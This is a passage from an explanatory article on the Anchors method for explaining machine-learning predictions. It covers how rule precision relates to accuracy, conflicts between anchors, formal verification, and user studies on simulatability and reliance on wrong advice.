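The model predicts a bad loan for 970 of the 1,000, so the rule's precision is 97%. But the model is right about only 610 of the 1,000 (the 600 it rejected who default and the 10 it accepted who repay), so its accuracy within the rule is 61%. Since *q* is 62%, the formula allows any accuracy from 59% to 65%.

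For any rule with precision *p*, and any number of classes, the model's accuracy on the cases the rule covers differs by at most 1 − *p* from *q*, the share of those cases that truly belong to the class the rule names. When the model predicts a bad loan, it is right exactly when the applicant defaults, so accuracy and *q* can differ only because of the exceptions to the rule. As precision rises towards 100%, accuracy approaches *q*, which can take any value. With a precision of 97%, the model is right in 92% to 98% of covered cases if 95% of the applicants default, but in only 27% to 33% if 30% of them do. The officer would see the same rule and the same precision in both situations.

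A model can have anchors with high precision and still be only a little more accurate than a coin toss. The anchors that Ribeiro and colleagues computed for a logistic regression model of rearrest had an average precision of 95.8% on cases not used to make the rules. Mohamed Siala, Jordi Planes and Joao Marques-Silva later rebuilt the experiment for *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, and their logistic regression was right on 60% of the test cases. Ribeiro and colleagues had balanced the data between the two outcomes, so a coin toss would be right about 50% of the time. The 60% covers all test cases, not only those under an anchor, so accuracy within the rules may have been higher or lower.

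The formula works only if *p* and *q* come from the same people. An anchor's precision is measured on altered applications, and nobody knows whether an applicant with one person's credit score and another person's income would have repaid. To find *q*, a lender needs real applicants with known outcomes, and must then measure the rule's precision again on them. Suppose precision is 99% on altered applications but 90% on real ones, and 62% of the real applicants default. Using 99% in the formula would suggest that the model is right in 61% to 63% of cases, when the correct range is 52% to 72%.

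A *q* from a lender's past records also leaves out rejected applicants, whose default rate may be quite different.

### One rule, different samples

A rule's precision depends on the altered cases the algorithm uses to test it. Suppose a lending model rejects everyone with a credit score of 649 or lower, except people who earn more than $150,000. Among real applicants with low scores, 2% earn that much, so the rule about the score has a precision of 98%. But the algorithm tests the rule by combining the low score with the rest of a randomly chosen application. If 8% of all applicants earn more than $150,000, precision on these combinations is 92%. This falls below the required precision, so the algorithm adds a condition about income.

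Both numbers are correct. The 98% describes how the model treats real applicants with low scores, and the 92% describes how it treats mixtures of applicants. An officer who wants to know what will happen to the next applicant with a low score needs the 98%, while a programmer looking for odd behaviour may learn more from the mixtures. Precision can also be higher on mixtures than on real cases, when exceptions are more common among the real cases. For tables, the difference seems to be small on average, since most of the anchors' average precisions in the 2018 experiments stayed above 95% on real cases.

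Anchors are less reassuring for images. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded from their beagle collages that features people would consider essential to a beagle, such as its legs, are not quite as essential to the network. This is a real finding about the network, but the anchor's precision is the share of collages that the network labels "beagle". It is poor evidence of how often the network would give that answer for ordinary photographs in which the same parts of a dog are visible. Switching to another explanation method, such as LIME, does not necessarily avoid the problem, because Anchors and LIME alter cases in closely related ways, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

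### Long rules near a decision boundary

The nine-condition anchor for the man with the 57% prediction is accurate but too narrow to be very useful. The model had 12 facts about him, and the rule specifies all of them except his type of employer, capital gains and hours of work.

Rules grow so long for close cases because small chances of changing the prediction add up across the facts left open. Suppose each open fact changes the prediction in 1.5% of altered cases, independently of the others. With three facts open, the prediction stays the same in 0.985³ of cases, or 95.6%, and the rule passes. With four open, it stays the same in only 94.1%, and the rule fails. A rule for a person described by 12 facts would therefore need nine conditions. If each open fact changed the prediction in only 0.4% of cases, all 12 could stay open and the rule would need no conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues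 write that almost any change to this man's record changes his prediction, so the three open facts must matter very little in his case.

Ribeiro and colleagues admit that a reader learns little about the model from such a rule except that the man is close to the decision boundary. Showing the probability of 57% would convey that more simply. Even the inference that he is close to the boundary is uncertain, because predictions of very rare classes may also need long rules. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases because it gives some idea of what pushes the prediction each way, although people may apply its weights to cases where they do not hold.

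Long rules appeared for every combination of model and dataset in the experiments that Siala and colleagues rebuilt. The longest anchor had at least 12 conditions in each case, and as many as 17 in some.

### Anchors that contradict each other

Ribeiro and colleagues expected high precision to make conflicts between anchors unlikely, and there is some truth in this. The model gives each applicant only one prediction, so anyone who satisfies two conflicting rules is an exception to at least one of them. If the rules have coverages *c*₁ and *c*₂ and precisions *p*₁ and *p*₂, all measured on the same population, the share of applicants who satisfy both is at most

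*c*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *c*₂ × (1 − *p*₂).

For two rules that each cover 20% of applicants with 95% precision, this is 2% of all applicants. High precision therefore keeps each overlap small, but it does not limit how many pairs of rules overlap, and a model may have hundreds of anchors.

Siala and colleagues found conflicts for every model and dataset, and counted them. For every pair of anchors with different predictions, they used a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, to check whether any case could satisfy both anchors. The table gives the share of these pairs that conflicted, with the model's accuracy on test data in brackets.

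| Model | Rearrest | Loans | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.31% (74.3%) | 2.47% (82.9%) | 4.03% (84.3%) |
| Random forest | 0.25% (75.5%) | 1.18% (83.6%) | 3.27% (85.6%) |
| Logistic regression | 7.81% (60.0%) | 9.38% (83.5%) | 7.86% (83.0%) |
| Neural network | 0.52% (71.5%) | 1.07% (82.5%) | 3.61% (83.6%) |

Percentages this low can still mean many conflicts. The 378 anchors for logistic regression on the income data formed 2,788 conflicting pairs, so the average anchor conflicted with about 15 others. The 321 anchors for the random forest on the rearrest data formed only 65 conflicting pairs.

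These figures refute the idea that anchors hardly ever conflict, but they do not show how many real people would get contradictory explanations or how often a loan officer would meet one. The solver only had to find a possible case, not an actual one. Siala and colleagues excluded contradictions within a single feature, such as a length that is both exactly 17 and greater than 30, but their automatic procedure did not exclude implausible combinations of different features. Each conflicting pair of rules also counts once, regardless of how many people, if any, satisfy both.

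Siala and colleagues observe that more accurate models tend to have fewer conflicts, and suggest that the quality of anchors depends on the quality of the model. Their results fit this for rearrest and income but not for loans. On loans, logistic regression was almost as accurate as the random forest but had about eight times its share of conflicts, and the least accurate model, the neural network, had the smallest share. The width of the rules may also matter, because wide rules overlap more easily. In the 2018 experiments, logistic regression had the widest anchors on all three datasets, but on loans they were only slightly wider than those for boosted trees, so width can't be the whole explanation.

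If a conflict occurs, Ribeiro and colleagues would alert the user, recommend a closer look and perhaps raise the precision threshold. A higher threshold shrinks the possible overlap, but when *ReasonX* raised the threshold for Anchors, the rules became longer and covered fewer cases.

### What theory proves about anchors for text

The proof about linear text classifiers is part of a larger analysis in *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022). The paper studies an idealised version of the algorithm that examines every possible set of words, finds those that are precise enough, keeps the shortest of them and chooses the most precise of what remains. It removes each word outside the set half the time, as the default code does. The models receive a count for each word, multiplied by a factor that is larger for words that appear in fewer documents.

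If a model ignores a word, the idealised algorithm never includes that word in an anchor, because it would make the rule longer without making it more precise. The algorithm used in practice estimates precision from samples, and Lopardo and colleagues found that its anchors can include ignored words. A word's presence in an anchor therefore does not prove that the model uses it.

The opposite can also happen, even in the idealised version. Lopardo and colleagues consider a model that calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!" the anchor consists of these two words, as it should. Suppose a review contains "good" once and "very" four times. If the rule fixes only "good", all four copies of "very" disappear in one out of 16 altered reviews. The prediction therefore stays positive in 93.75% of the altered reviews, which is below 95%, so the anchor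 still needs "very". With five copies, all of them disappear in only one out of 32, so precision is 96.9% and the anchor is just "good".

A reader of this anchor would expect the model to call "Food is good" positive, but it would not, because it still requires "very". The rule is valid for altered copies of a review that is full of the word "very", but misleading for most other reviews. When Lopardo and colleagues ran the official software 100 times on each version of the review, "very" disappeared from most of the anchors once they had added the fifth copy of the word.

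For linear classifiers, the theory supports the method better and gives the order in which words enter the anchor. Under some assumptions, such as that the anchor contains no more than half of the document, the idealised algorithm ranks the favourable words by the model's weight multiplied by the rarity factor and adds them from the top. To test whether the real software does the same, Lopardo and colleagues compared its anchors with the top words in this ranking. They measured agreement as the number of words in both lists divided by the number in either. Average agreement was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp business reviews, and 0.32 for IMDB film reviews.

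Agreement was much better when the model was unsure. For predictions with a probability below 75%, it was 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 on the same three sets. When a model is very confident, you can delete many words without changing its answer, so many different short rules are precise enough. The official code picks one of these rules more or less at random, whereas the idealised version would pick the most precise. Two people who ask for an explanation of the same confident prediction may therefore see different words, and neither list necessarily includes the most important ones.

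Lopardo and colleagues have no such proof for neural networks, but they found that anchors for networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers tended to contain the words to which the output was most sensitive, with sensitivity again adjusted for word rarity. Average agreement was between 0.45 and 0.76. They conjecture that something similar holds for any model whose output changes smoothly with its input.

### Rules with a logical guarantee

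An anchor with exceptions narrows down what the model could be only if the model belongs to a restricted class. Günther and colleagues measure how well the models that remain possible can fit random labels. An anchor does not lower this measure in general if one knows only that the model is a decision tree, but it does if one also knows that the tree is shallow.

This is because a deep tree can isolate any one applicant in a tiny region and give that person a different prediction. For any list of other applicants with low scores, and any predictions chosen for them, some tree makes those predictions while the rule about 649 still has a precision of 97%. A tree only three questions deep can't make so many exceptions. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust a model is along with its explanations. Their result covers the worst case. A lender who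 trained a model on ordinary data has little reason to expect exceptions around exactly the people who apply next, though the rule alone doesn't exclude them.

Logical methods produce rules without exceptions. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the same prediction for every possible input sharing those facts. Removing any one of the facts would break the guarantee. To check a rule, a solver searches a logical description of the model for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction. The rule holds everywhere if no such input exists; otherwise, the user gets a counterexample.

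*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) checked whether the facts named in anchors and LIME explanations are enough to guarantee the prediction, using boosted-tree models on five datasets. It calls explanations that fail this check "optimistic".

| Dataset | Optimistic anchors | Optimistic LIME explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| Loans (lending) | 3.0% | 24.0% |
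| Rearrest (recidivism) | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| Rearrest (compas) | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| Credit risk (german) | 99.7% | 85.3% |

These numbers look worse than they are, because a single counterexample among all possible inputs makes an anchor optimistic, even if its precision is 99.9%. The formal definition of an anchor requires only 95%. The informal description in the 2018 paper is stronger, stating that "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) takes this sentence literally and argues that, if it were true, a solver should be able to confirm it. That is a fair objection to the sentence, although Ribeiro and colleagues go on to say that the prediction is "(almost) always" the same. The objection also matters for users, because a rule such as "IF credit score is at most 649 THEN bad loan" gives them no sign that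 there may be exceptions.

Some counterexamples also describe cases that cannot occur, such as an unemployed person with a large salary. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) extracted background knowledge about which combinations of feature values are possible and excluded the others. This removed some counterexamples, but LIME, SHAP and Anchors still produced some incorrect explanations on most datasets. The great majority of the correct explanations contained more facts than necessary.

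A rule with a logical guarantee has a precision of exactly 100%, so the accuracy within it equals *q*. If the model rejected all 1,000 applicants in the invented example, a solver could prove the rule about 649, even though the model would be wrong about the 380 who repay.

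## Whether people can predict a model from its rules

An accurate rule helps a loan officer only if she applies it correctly. She might wrongly apply the rule about 649 to an applicant with a score of 655, or assume that everyone above 649 gets a loan. Researchers look for such mistakes by asking people to predict what a model will do with new cases. The better people predict this, the more "simulatable" the model is.

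Simulatability matters for trust because an officer who can predict a model's output can also anticipate some of its errors, if she knows something the rule leaves out, such as why certain applicants have low scores. Without that knowledge, she could predict every rejection and still not know which ones are wrong.

Simulation tests hide the model's output from participants, unlike experiments on reliance. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), for example, withheld the AI's classification during the test because participants could otherwise have copied it. A high score is therefore evidence that people understand the model, but only indirect evidence that they will rely on it at the right times.

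Ribeiro and colleagues care most about human precision, the share of a person's confident predictions about the model that are correct. They argue that people who are often sure and often mistaken don't really understand the model. Human precision can be far lower than the rule's own precision. People who apply a rule with 97% precision to cases it doesn't cover may be wrong much more than 3% of the time.

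### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their anchors on real cases and compared them with LIME using simulated users. An anchor user is easy to simulate because the program predicts the rule's class for every case that meets the conditions and makes no prediction for the rest. Simulating a LIME user requires guessing what people would do, because LIME's weights don't specify which cases they apply to.

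The simulated "naive" LIME user applies the weights from one person's explanation to every other person, however different the two people are. For logistic regression on the income data, the anchor user's predictions were right 95.6% of the time and the naive LIME user's 81.0%. The gap was widest for the neural network that predicted rearrest, at 93.4% against 65.7%. However, the average anchor on the income data let its user make a prediction for only about a tenth of the cases, while the naive LIME user made one for every case.

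This comparison is a little unfair to LIME, because it assumes that the anchor user never misapplies a rule but that the LIME user applies weights to every case. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also simulated a cautious LIME user, who answers only when the weights give a probability above some threshold. They used the test answers to choose thresholds that made this user exactly as precise as the anchor user. The cautious LIME user answered more cases than the anchor user in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset, including all three on the income dataset. The anchor user answered more in the other four, including all three on the loans dataset.

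So neither kind of explanation was clearly more informative to a user who knew how far to trust it. But the right threshold for LIME varied from 67% to 91%, and a real person would have no way of finding it. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which presents an earlier version of Anchors, acknowledges that only experiments with people can show how they use LIME.

### Twenty-six students and an "I don't know" option

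For the 2018 experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course, and showed them real anchors and LIME explanations. On the income and rearrest data, the students first saw 10 predictions without explanations, then tried to predict the model's output for 10 random new cases. They predicted 10 more cases after seeing one explanation, and another 10 after seeing two. Each student saw anchors for one dataset and LIME explanations for the other.

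The students also predicted how a system would answer questions about two pictures, choosing from five possible answers. They did 20 questions before the explanation and 20 after it. In all the tasks, they were to predict only if they felt very confident, and to choose "I don't know" otherwise.

The table shows human precision, with the share of cases the students answered in brackets.

| Explanations seen | Income | Rearrest | First picture | Second picture |
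|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% (79.6%) | 83.1% (63.5%) | 61.5% (39.8%) | 68.4% (30.8%) |
| One from LIME | 68.3% (89.2%) | 98.1% (55.4%) | 57.5% (71.5%) | 76.3% (54.2%) |
| One anchor | 100.0% (43.1%) | 97.8% (24.6%) | 93.0% (31.9%) | 98.9% (27.3%) |
| Two from LIME | 89.9% (78.5%) | 72.9% (63.1%) | | |
| Two anchors | 87.4% (62.3%) | 95.8% (45.4%) | | |

After seeing one anchor on the income data, the students made no confident mistakes, but they answered fewer than half of the cases. With one LIME explanation, they answered nearly nine in ten cases, and almost a third of those answers were wrong. The students were also faster with anchors than with LIME in every comparison. On the income data, a prediction took 13.0 seconds with one anchor, 28.5 with one LIME explanation and 29.8 with no explanation.

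LIME matched or beat anchors in two comparisons. On the rearrest data, students with one LIME explanation had practically the same precision as students with one anchor, and they answered more than twice as many cases. On the income data, two LIME explanations beat two anchors on both precision and the share of cases answered. LIME did worst on the first picture, where students answered much more often than they had with no explanation but were right slightly less often.

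Human precision on income fell from 100.0% to 87.4% when students saw a second anchor, and the reason is unclear. They also answered more cases, so they may have started answering some that neither rule covered. They may also have answered uncovered cases when they had seen only one anchor. In the simulations, the average anchor covered at most 10.7% of cases on income and 6.8% on rearrest, yet after one anchor the students answered 43.1% and 24.6%. Either they saw unusually broad anchors, or they often answered when no rule applied. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the students knew to choose "I don't know" when the rule did not apply, but they do not report how many test cases the rules covered.

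These percentages are based on few predictions. If half the students had anchors for the rearrest data, 13 people made 10 predictions each after the first anchor. They were confident about roughly 32 of the 130 cases, so one more mistake would have lowered their precision by about three points. Practice may also explain some of the improvement over the round without explanations, because that round always came first, but it can't explain the differences between anchors and LIME.

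Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors to LIME, and 24 expected to be more precise with anchors. The other two expected to do better with LIME but did better with anchors. Many said that applying a rule was easier than combining weights, especially when they had more than one explanation.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) used Anchors because of the high human precision reported in 2018, and described the method as one of the best available. The 2018 experiment is limited support for that view, because it tested only 26 students and let them skip any case they found hard.

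### A harder test

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) did not let participants skip any predictions. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics and kept the results of 29. Each student worked with one explanation method at a time, using either film review excerpts or the same income data as the 2018 study. Hase and Bansal generated the anchors with the original software and settings.

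Besides LIME and Anchors, Hase and Bansal tested three other methods. The prototype method shows the known example most similar to the case, and the decision boundary method changes the case step by step until the prediction flips. The composite method shows all four kinds of explanation together.

The study used two tests. In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In counterfactual simulation, students saw a case, its true label and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the case. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with it. Comparing each student's answers before and after seeing the explanations shows the effect of the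 explanations.

Hase and Bansal also made sure that knowing the right answer would not help. The income model was right about 83% of the time, so in a random sample, a student who was good at guessing people's incomes would predict the model well without understanding it. In the forward test, the model was wrong in half of the cases, so guessing incomes would do no better than chance. In the counterfactual test, the model's prediction changed for half of the edited cases.

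Here are the results for anchors, in percentage points. The accuracy before explanations is an average over the students in all five groups.

| Responses included | Accuracy before | Change with anchors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, both tests | 62.7% | +1.7 | −7.7 to +11.1 |
| Income data, both tests | 70.7% | +5.0 | −3.6 to +13.6 |
| Forward simulation, both datasets | 69.7% | +0.9 | −9.6 to +11.3 |
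| Counterfactual simulation, both datasets | 63.1% | +5.7 | −2.3 to +13.6 |

All four estimates are positive, but the last two rows regroup the same 396 responses as the first two, so they are not separate experiments. Every interval includes zero. The results are consistent with no improvement in simulatability from anchors, and also with a gain of 10 points. Hase and Bansal advise caution because the intervals are so wide.

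Only two of the 20 estimates, which covered five methods and four groupings, were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points (±8.8), and the prototype method raised it in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points (±8.6). Even if no explanation helped anyone, about one of the 20 estimates would, on average, pass the usual 5% test by chance.

*Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) overstates the study's result by citing it as finding that LIME outperformed Anchors and other explanations on tabular data. LIME's estimated gain on the income data was about 6 points larger than that of Anchors, but the margin of error on this difference is roughly 12 points. The study supports the claim that LIME improved on giving no explanation, but it doesn't establish that LIME outperformed Anchors.

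An anchor can fail to help, as it did with one of the film reviews. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced this word with "teary" and changed two others, and the model's prediction became negative. The anchor no longer applied, so it told the students nothing about the new sentence. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers for this case were right after the explanations. A student who assumed that a positive prediction required "bittersweet" would have answered correctly, but by faulty reasoning, because an anchor is only a sufficient condition.

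### Ratings and real gains

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". Anchors averaged 3.9 for film reviews and 5.0 for the income data, while LIME averaged 4.8 and 5.4. The composite explanations got some of the highest ratings, but they raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points.

There was no clear sign that students were right more often after explanations they rated highly, as they should have been if they could tell which explanations helped them. In the counterfactual test on film reviews, the difference in accuracy between a rating of 5 and a rating of 4 was somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income data was almost the same. There may still be a modest link, but these ratings would be a poor guide for choosing an explanation method.

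Students also gave fairly high ratings to explanations of wrong predictions, so an explanation can seem to account well for a mistake. On the income data, the average rating over all methods was 4.6 when the model was wrong and 5.1 when it was right, and the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the instructions from Hase and Bansal, who told students to rate whether the explanation showed the model's reasons, regardless of whether the prediction was correct.

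### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is probably the "I don't know" option. If the students in 2018 had been forced to answer, and had tossed a coin for each case they skipped, one anchor on the income data would have given them 43.1 right answers per 100 cases from their confident predictions, plus half of the other 56.9, for a total of about 72. With one LIME explanation, they would have had 68.3% of 89.2, or 60.9, plus half of the remaining 10.8, for a total of about 66. The anchor's lead would have shrunk from 32 points to 5.

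The same calculation for the other rounds gives the following accuracies.

| | One from LIME | One anchor | Two from LIME | Two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66% | 72% | 81% | 73% |
| Rearrest | 77% | 62% | 64% | 71% |

Anchors do better in two comparisons and LIME in the other two. Without explanations, the students would have scored 54% on income and 71% on rearrest, so on rearrest they would have done worse with one anchor than with no explanation. These figures are rough, since real students would probably guess better than a coin flip. But they show that the large advantage for anchors in 2018 depends on not counting skipped cases against them.

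Hase and Bansal object that such scoring favours overly narrow explanations. With an anchor that covered only three applicants, people could predict with 100% precision yet learn almost nothing about the model. In a talk on the study, they suggest penalising abstention instead of forcing people to answer.

However, a loan officer who can pass a doubtful case to a colleague benefits from knowing where her knowledge of the model ends, and requiring people to answer every case hides that benefit. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which tests language models' explanations of their own answers, also counts precision only over cases that people can work out from the explanation, and measures generality separately. Reporting both numbers, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with precision and coverage, seems better than reporting either alone.

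Forced answers should matter most when few test cases fall under a rule, and neither study reports how many did. In the counterfactual test, the anchor suggests that the prediction will stay the same if an edit leaves its conditions intact. When an edit breaks one of them, the student has to guess, because the anchor doesn't indicate whether the prediction will change. A student who knows that half of the predictions change might guess that this one will too.

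Hase and Bansal's students also had more to remember in forward simulation than the students in the 2018 study. They read 16 explanations, then predicted new cases without being able to look back at them, and some said they found it hard to retain what they had learned. The 2018 students had only one or two explanations to learn from. Hase and Bansal also did not use submodular pick, which chooses a varied set of examples, and they acknowledge that anchors and LIME might do better in forward simulation with it.

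Ribeiro and colleagues tested their students on new cases, so reusing the explained cases as test cases does not account for the disagreement. Hase and Bansal criticise three other studies for such reuse, because an explanation of a case can reveal the model's answer for it. The participants do not obviously differ either. Both studies used small groups of students with technical training, who may find rules and weights easier to use than a loan officer would.

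### Later tests

Later researchers have mostly asked other questions instead of repeating the 2018 experiment. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) replaced the people with a program, a machine-learning model trained to predict another model's output from a case and its explanation. They report that the results corroborate Hase and Bansal's findings. But the program received the explanation of the same case it had to predict, a design Hase and Bansal had avoided in their forward test. The result shows that a program can extract information from an explanation, which a person may fail to do. Chen and colleagues intend the method to be used to choose explanations for experiments with people, not to replace those experiments.

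Other studies included Anchors but measured something else. *AI Explainability* compared four methods, including Anchors, in a laboratory experiment using eye-tracking, questionnaires and interviews. Participants did not necessarily prefer simple explanations, and their preferences varied with their experience of AI, so the 21 students who preferred anchors in 2018 may not be typical. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared how well people understood anchors and five other displays. An experiment on insulin advice also tested understanding, but used contrastive rules instead of anchors.

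Simulation tests of other explanations have also had disappointing results, so the small gains in Hase and Bansal's study are not unique to rules. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit the inputs during training and see how the predictions and explanations changed. They still predicted the model's output only slightly better than chance, and the explanations did not improve their accuracy, even for linear models.

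People can trust one kind of explanation more than another even when it doesn't help them predict a system any better. *Features of Explainability* (2022) tested 127 volunteers on the decisions of a simple AI system, without using anchors. Some participants saw causal explanations, which gave the reason for a decision, and others saw counterfactual ones, which described how it could have been different. The counterfactual explanations led to no better predictions than the causal ones, but people found them more satisfying and trusted them more.

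## Experiments on rules that explain wrong predictions

A researcher could test whether rules make loan officers more likely to accept wrong predictions by showing the same wrong predictions to two groups of officers, giving the rules to only one group, and counting how often each group accepts the predictions. Few experiments use a design close to this. Some only compare rules with other kinds of explanation, and some compare trust in right and wrong predictions without a group that saw no explanation. Several also use hand-made rules or other stand-ins instead of real anchors.

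### Rules about insulin doses

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2020) tested hand-made rules fairly directly. In two experiments, each with 45 people, an invented system gave advice on insulin doses. People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, and the right dose depends on things such as exercise, sleep and temperature. The participants did not have diabetes but imagined that they did. They read three facts about a situation, saw whether the system advised a higher or lower dose than usual, and chose a dose themselves.

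One group saw only the advice. A second group also saw a contrastive rule, which explained why the system had given this advice rather than the alternative. In the paper's example, the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. An anchor would give only the condition for the lower dose. The third group saw two past situations instead of a rule. The same advice had been right in one, which resembled the current situation, and the alternative had been right in the other.

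Van der Waa and colleagues expected rules to improve understanding but persuade people very little, because a rule is factual and offers hardly any evidence that the advice is correct. They expected examples to do the opposite, because examples show the system's past successes.

The first experiment tested understanding. Participants went through 18 situations with the system's advice, then predicted its advice in 30 new ones and picked out the fact that had decided it. The group given rules was significantly better at picking out the decisive fact than either of the other groups (p < .001). That task was not very hard, though, since people without any explanation got nearly 70% right, compared with 33% for guessing. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the advice (p = .264). The paper reports the same test statistic and effect size for both tasks, which must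 be a mistake, so the size of any effect on prediction is unclear.

People who saw rules also rated their own understanding higher than people who saw no explanation (p = .001). But across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation with how well people predicted the advice (r = −0.007). The rules therefore made people feel they understood the system better without making them measurably better at predicting it. Similarly, the students in Hase and Bansal's study gave high ratings to explanations that had not clearly helped them.

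### Following insulin advice that is wrong

The second experiment had 45 new participants and a system that was wrong a third of the time because of faulty thresholds. For example, warm weather called for a higher dose above 26 degrees, but the system used a threshold of 31. It also used a threshold of 20 minutes of planned exercise instead of 17, and set the level of tension that calls for a higher dose too high. At 28 degrees, the system could therefore give the wrong advice along with a faithful rule, as with the applicant with 640.

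After each of the first 18 decisions, participants found out whether they had chosen the right dose. This gave them a chance to learn when the system made mistakes, and the group with rules arguably had the best chance because they could see the thresholds. Everyone then made 30 more decisions with the system's advice.

People with rules followed the advice more often than people without an explanation (p = .049), and so did people with examples (p < .001). Van der Waa and colleagues had expected this of examples but not of rules. The difference between rules and examples was not significant (p = .068). The type of explanation accounted for a large share of the variation in how often people followed the advice (partial η² = .361, where 0 means none).

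The result for rules is fragile because it excludes one person in that group who followed the advice only a third of the time, and the researchers report that the exclusion changed the outcome of the analysis. Including this person would lower the group's average and increase its spread, so the p-value of .049 would almost certainly rise above the usual limit of .05. The result for examples is much stronger.

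Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that both kinds of explanation led people to follow the advice more often "even when this advice was incorrect". However, their test counted how often people followed the advice in total, without separating right advice from wrong. One can still learn something about wrong advice by also looking at correct decisions. Let *A* be the share of all advice that people follow, *C* the share of their decisions that are correct, and *F*, as before, the rate at which they accept wrong advice. There are only two possible doses, so anyone who rejects wrong advice chooses correctly. If two thirds of the advice is right, then

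*F* = 0.5 + 1.5 × (*A* − *C*).

Suppose a rule raises *A*, the rate at which people follow advice, by 15 percentage points and *C*, the rate of correct decisions, by 3. Acceptance of wrong advice then rises by 1.5 times the 12-point difference, or 18 points. It stays the same only if *C* rises by as much as *A*.

Correct decisions did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .192). Van der Waa and colleagues describe the improvements with explanations as small, and the largest was for examples. If rules improved decisions less than they increased how often people followed the advice, then people with rules accepted more wrong advice. This is the most likely reading, but with only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain in correct decisions. It is therefore only suggestive evidence that rules increase overreliance.

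Participants were poor judges of how well they handled the advice. Their self-rated ability to tell right advice from wrong did not correlate significantly with their correct decisions (r = .146). They also overestimated the system's accuracy, on average guessing that it was right 74.8% of the time when it was actually right 66.7% of the time.

### Real anchors on income and reoffending

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* compared predictions shown with real anchors to the same predictions shown without an explanation, and it analysed right and wrong predictions separately. The researchers recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half judged whether a person had a high income, and the other half judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For each task, 50 people worked without AI,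 50 saw a model's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an anchor.

After 10 practice cases, each person judged 50 more. They decided once per case, after seeing any prediction or anchor, then rated their confidence and found out whether they were right. The researchers drew a different random set of cases for each person. On average, the model was wrong in about 16% of the income cases and 31% of the reoffending cases. A typical participant therefore saw about eight wrong predictions on income or 15 on reoffending.

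On the income task, people who saw only the model's prediction made more correct decisions than people working alone (p < .01). Adding an anchor did not significantly improve decisions further (p = .28). On the reoffending task, none of the three groups differed significantly. People working alone were right 63.7% of the time on that task, not far below the model, so its predictions could help them less.

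People followed the model's right predictions significantly more often than its wrong ones, so they had some ability to spot mistakes. They were better at this on the income task. But anchors had no significant effect on how often people followed the predictions (p = .62), and their effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong predictions. The paper's chart of these rates combines people who saw anchors with those who did not, so it doesn't show how often people who saw an anchor accepted wrong predictions.

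This experiment provides the best available evidence on real anchors in this group of experiments, because its two tasks include roughly 1,200 decisions about wrong predictions with an anchor and a similar number without. It makes a large increase in overreliance unlikely, at least under its conditions, but it could have missed a small effect. If people's rates of accepting wrong predictions varied with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is only an assumption, the difference between two groups of 100 people would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way.

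The study conditions may also have weakened the anchors' influence. People who saw anchors didn't take meaningfully longer to decide than people who saw only the prediction. This doesn't prove that they ignored the anchors, which are quick to read, but a paid participant working through 50 cases has little reason to study each rule. Participants could also learn how reliable the model was from feedback after every case, which a loan officer rarely gets.

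Anchors may also have a downside, though the evidence is weak. On the reoffending task, 10 of the 50 people who saw only predictions were right more often than the model, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw anchors. Anchors could have made people give up good judgements of their own, since people who follow every prediction can't beat the model. But a difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time if anchors had no effect (by Fisher's exact test), and the data on whether people followed predictions do not support this explanation.

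### Real anchors on loan applications

In a more recent experiment, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) showed anchors to people deciding on loans. They recruited 288 people online, most with little experience of loan approval. Each participant accepted or rejected eight applications for practice, with feedback, and then eight more without feedback, with a bonus of £0.12 for each correct decision. The model, an ensemble of 100 decision trees, was right about 83% of the time on test data, and participants who saw its predictions were told this figure. Cau and Spano deliberately included a higher share of mistakes in the eight final cases, where the model was wrong three times.

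The participants were split evenly into six groups. One group had no AI, and a second saw the model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. The other four saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: an anchor, SHAP weights, three similar applications, or three altered versions of the application that would have received a different prediction (counterfactual explanations). Each anchor appeared as a table with one condition of the rule per row, along with the rule's precision and coverage.

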